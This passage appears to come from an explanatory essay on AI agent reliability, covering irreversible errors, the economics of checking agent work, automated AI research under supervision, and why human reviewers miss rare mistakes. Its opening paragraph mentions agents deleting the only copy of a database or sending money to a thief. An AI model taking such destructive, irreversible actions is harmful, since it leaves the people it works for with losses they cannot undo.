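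Some digital work belongs in this group too. An agent can delete the only copy of a database or send money to a thief. Patel points out that a coding agent with a human driver's rate of accidents, about one every seven years, would have its first one much sooner because it writes code continuously. OpenAI's agents already run for the equivalent of 5.7 working days per researcher each day. At that level of use, a hypothetical laboratory with 1,000 researchers would see an error that occurs once in seven years of work about three times a day.

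**AI with large economic effects.** Work whose errors people can find and redo needs much less reliability. Take a three-hour task that an agent completes 46% of the time, and suppose a person needs 20 minutes to check the result and redoes the task if it is wrong. The person's average time is

20 + 0.54 × 180 ≈ 117 minutes,

which saves about a third of the three hours although the agent fails more often than it succeeds. Delegating pays as long as the check takes less than about 83 minutes. This helps explain why, in an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents.

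AI research is largely work of this kind, as are AI proofs in mathematics. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised fourteen others when a sign error turned up in its results the day after their release. Mistakes in a manuscript take time to fix, but they can be corrected, unlike a car collision. AI could therefore speed up its own development well before anyone can trust it to work alone in an ambulance. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a goal of building, by March 2028, an automated researcher that works under human supervision.

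The economic effects may still lag behind AI's capabilities. Karpathy expects that even with AGI, annual growth will stay at roughly the 2% of the past two and a half centuries. Jobs that combine checkable work with a few irreversible decisions will still need people, and the time those people spend checking limits how much a company can delegate to AI.

Checking also gets harder as AI gets better, because people overlook what they rarely see. If reviewers of AI work missed 7% of common errors and 30% of rare ones, as people did in the image-search experiment, cutting an agent's error rate from 50% to 1% would reduce the error rate after review from 3.5% to 0.3%. The agent would make 50 times fewer mistakes, but only about 12 times fewer would get past the reviewer, and those would tend to be unusual.
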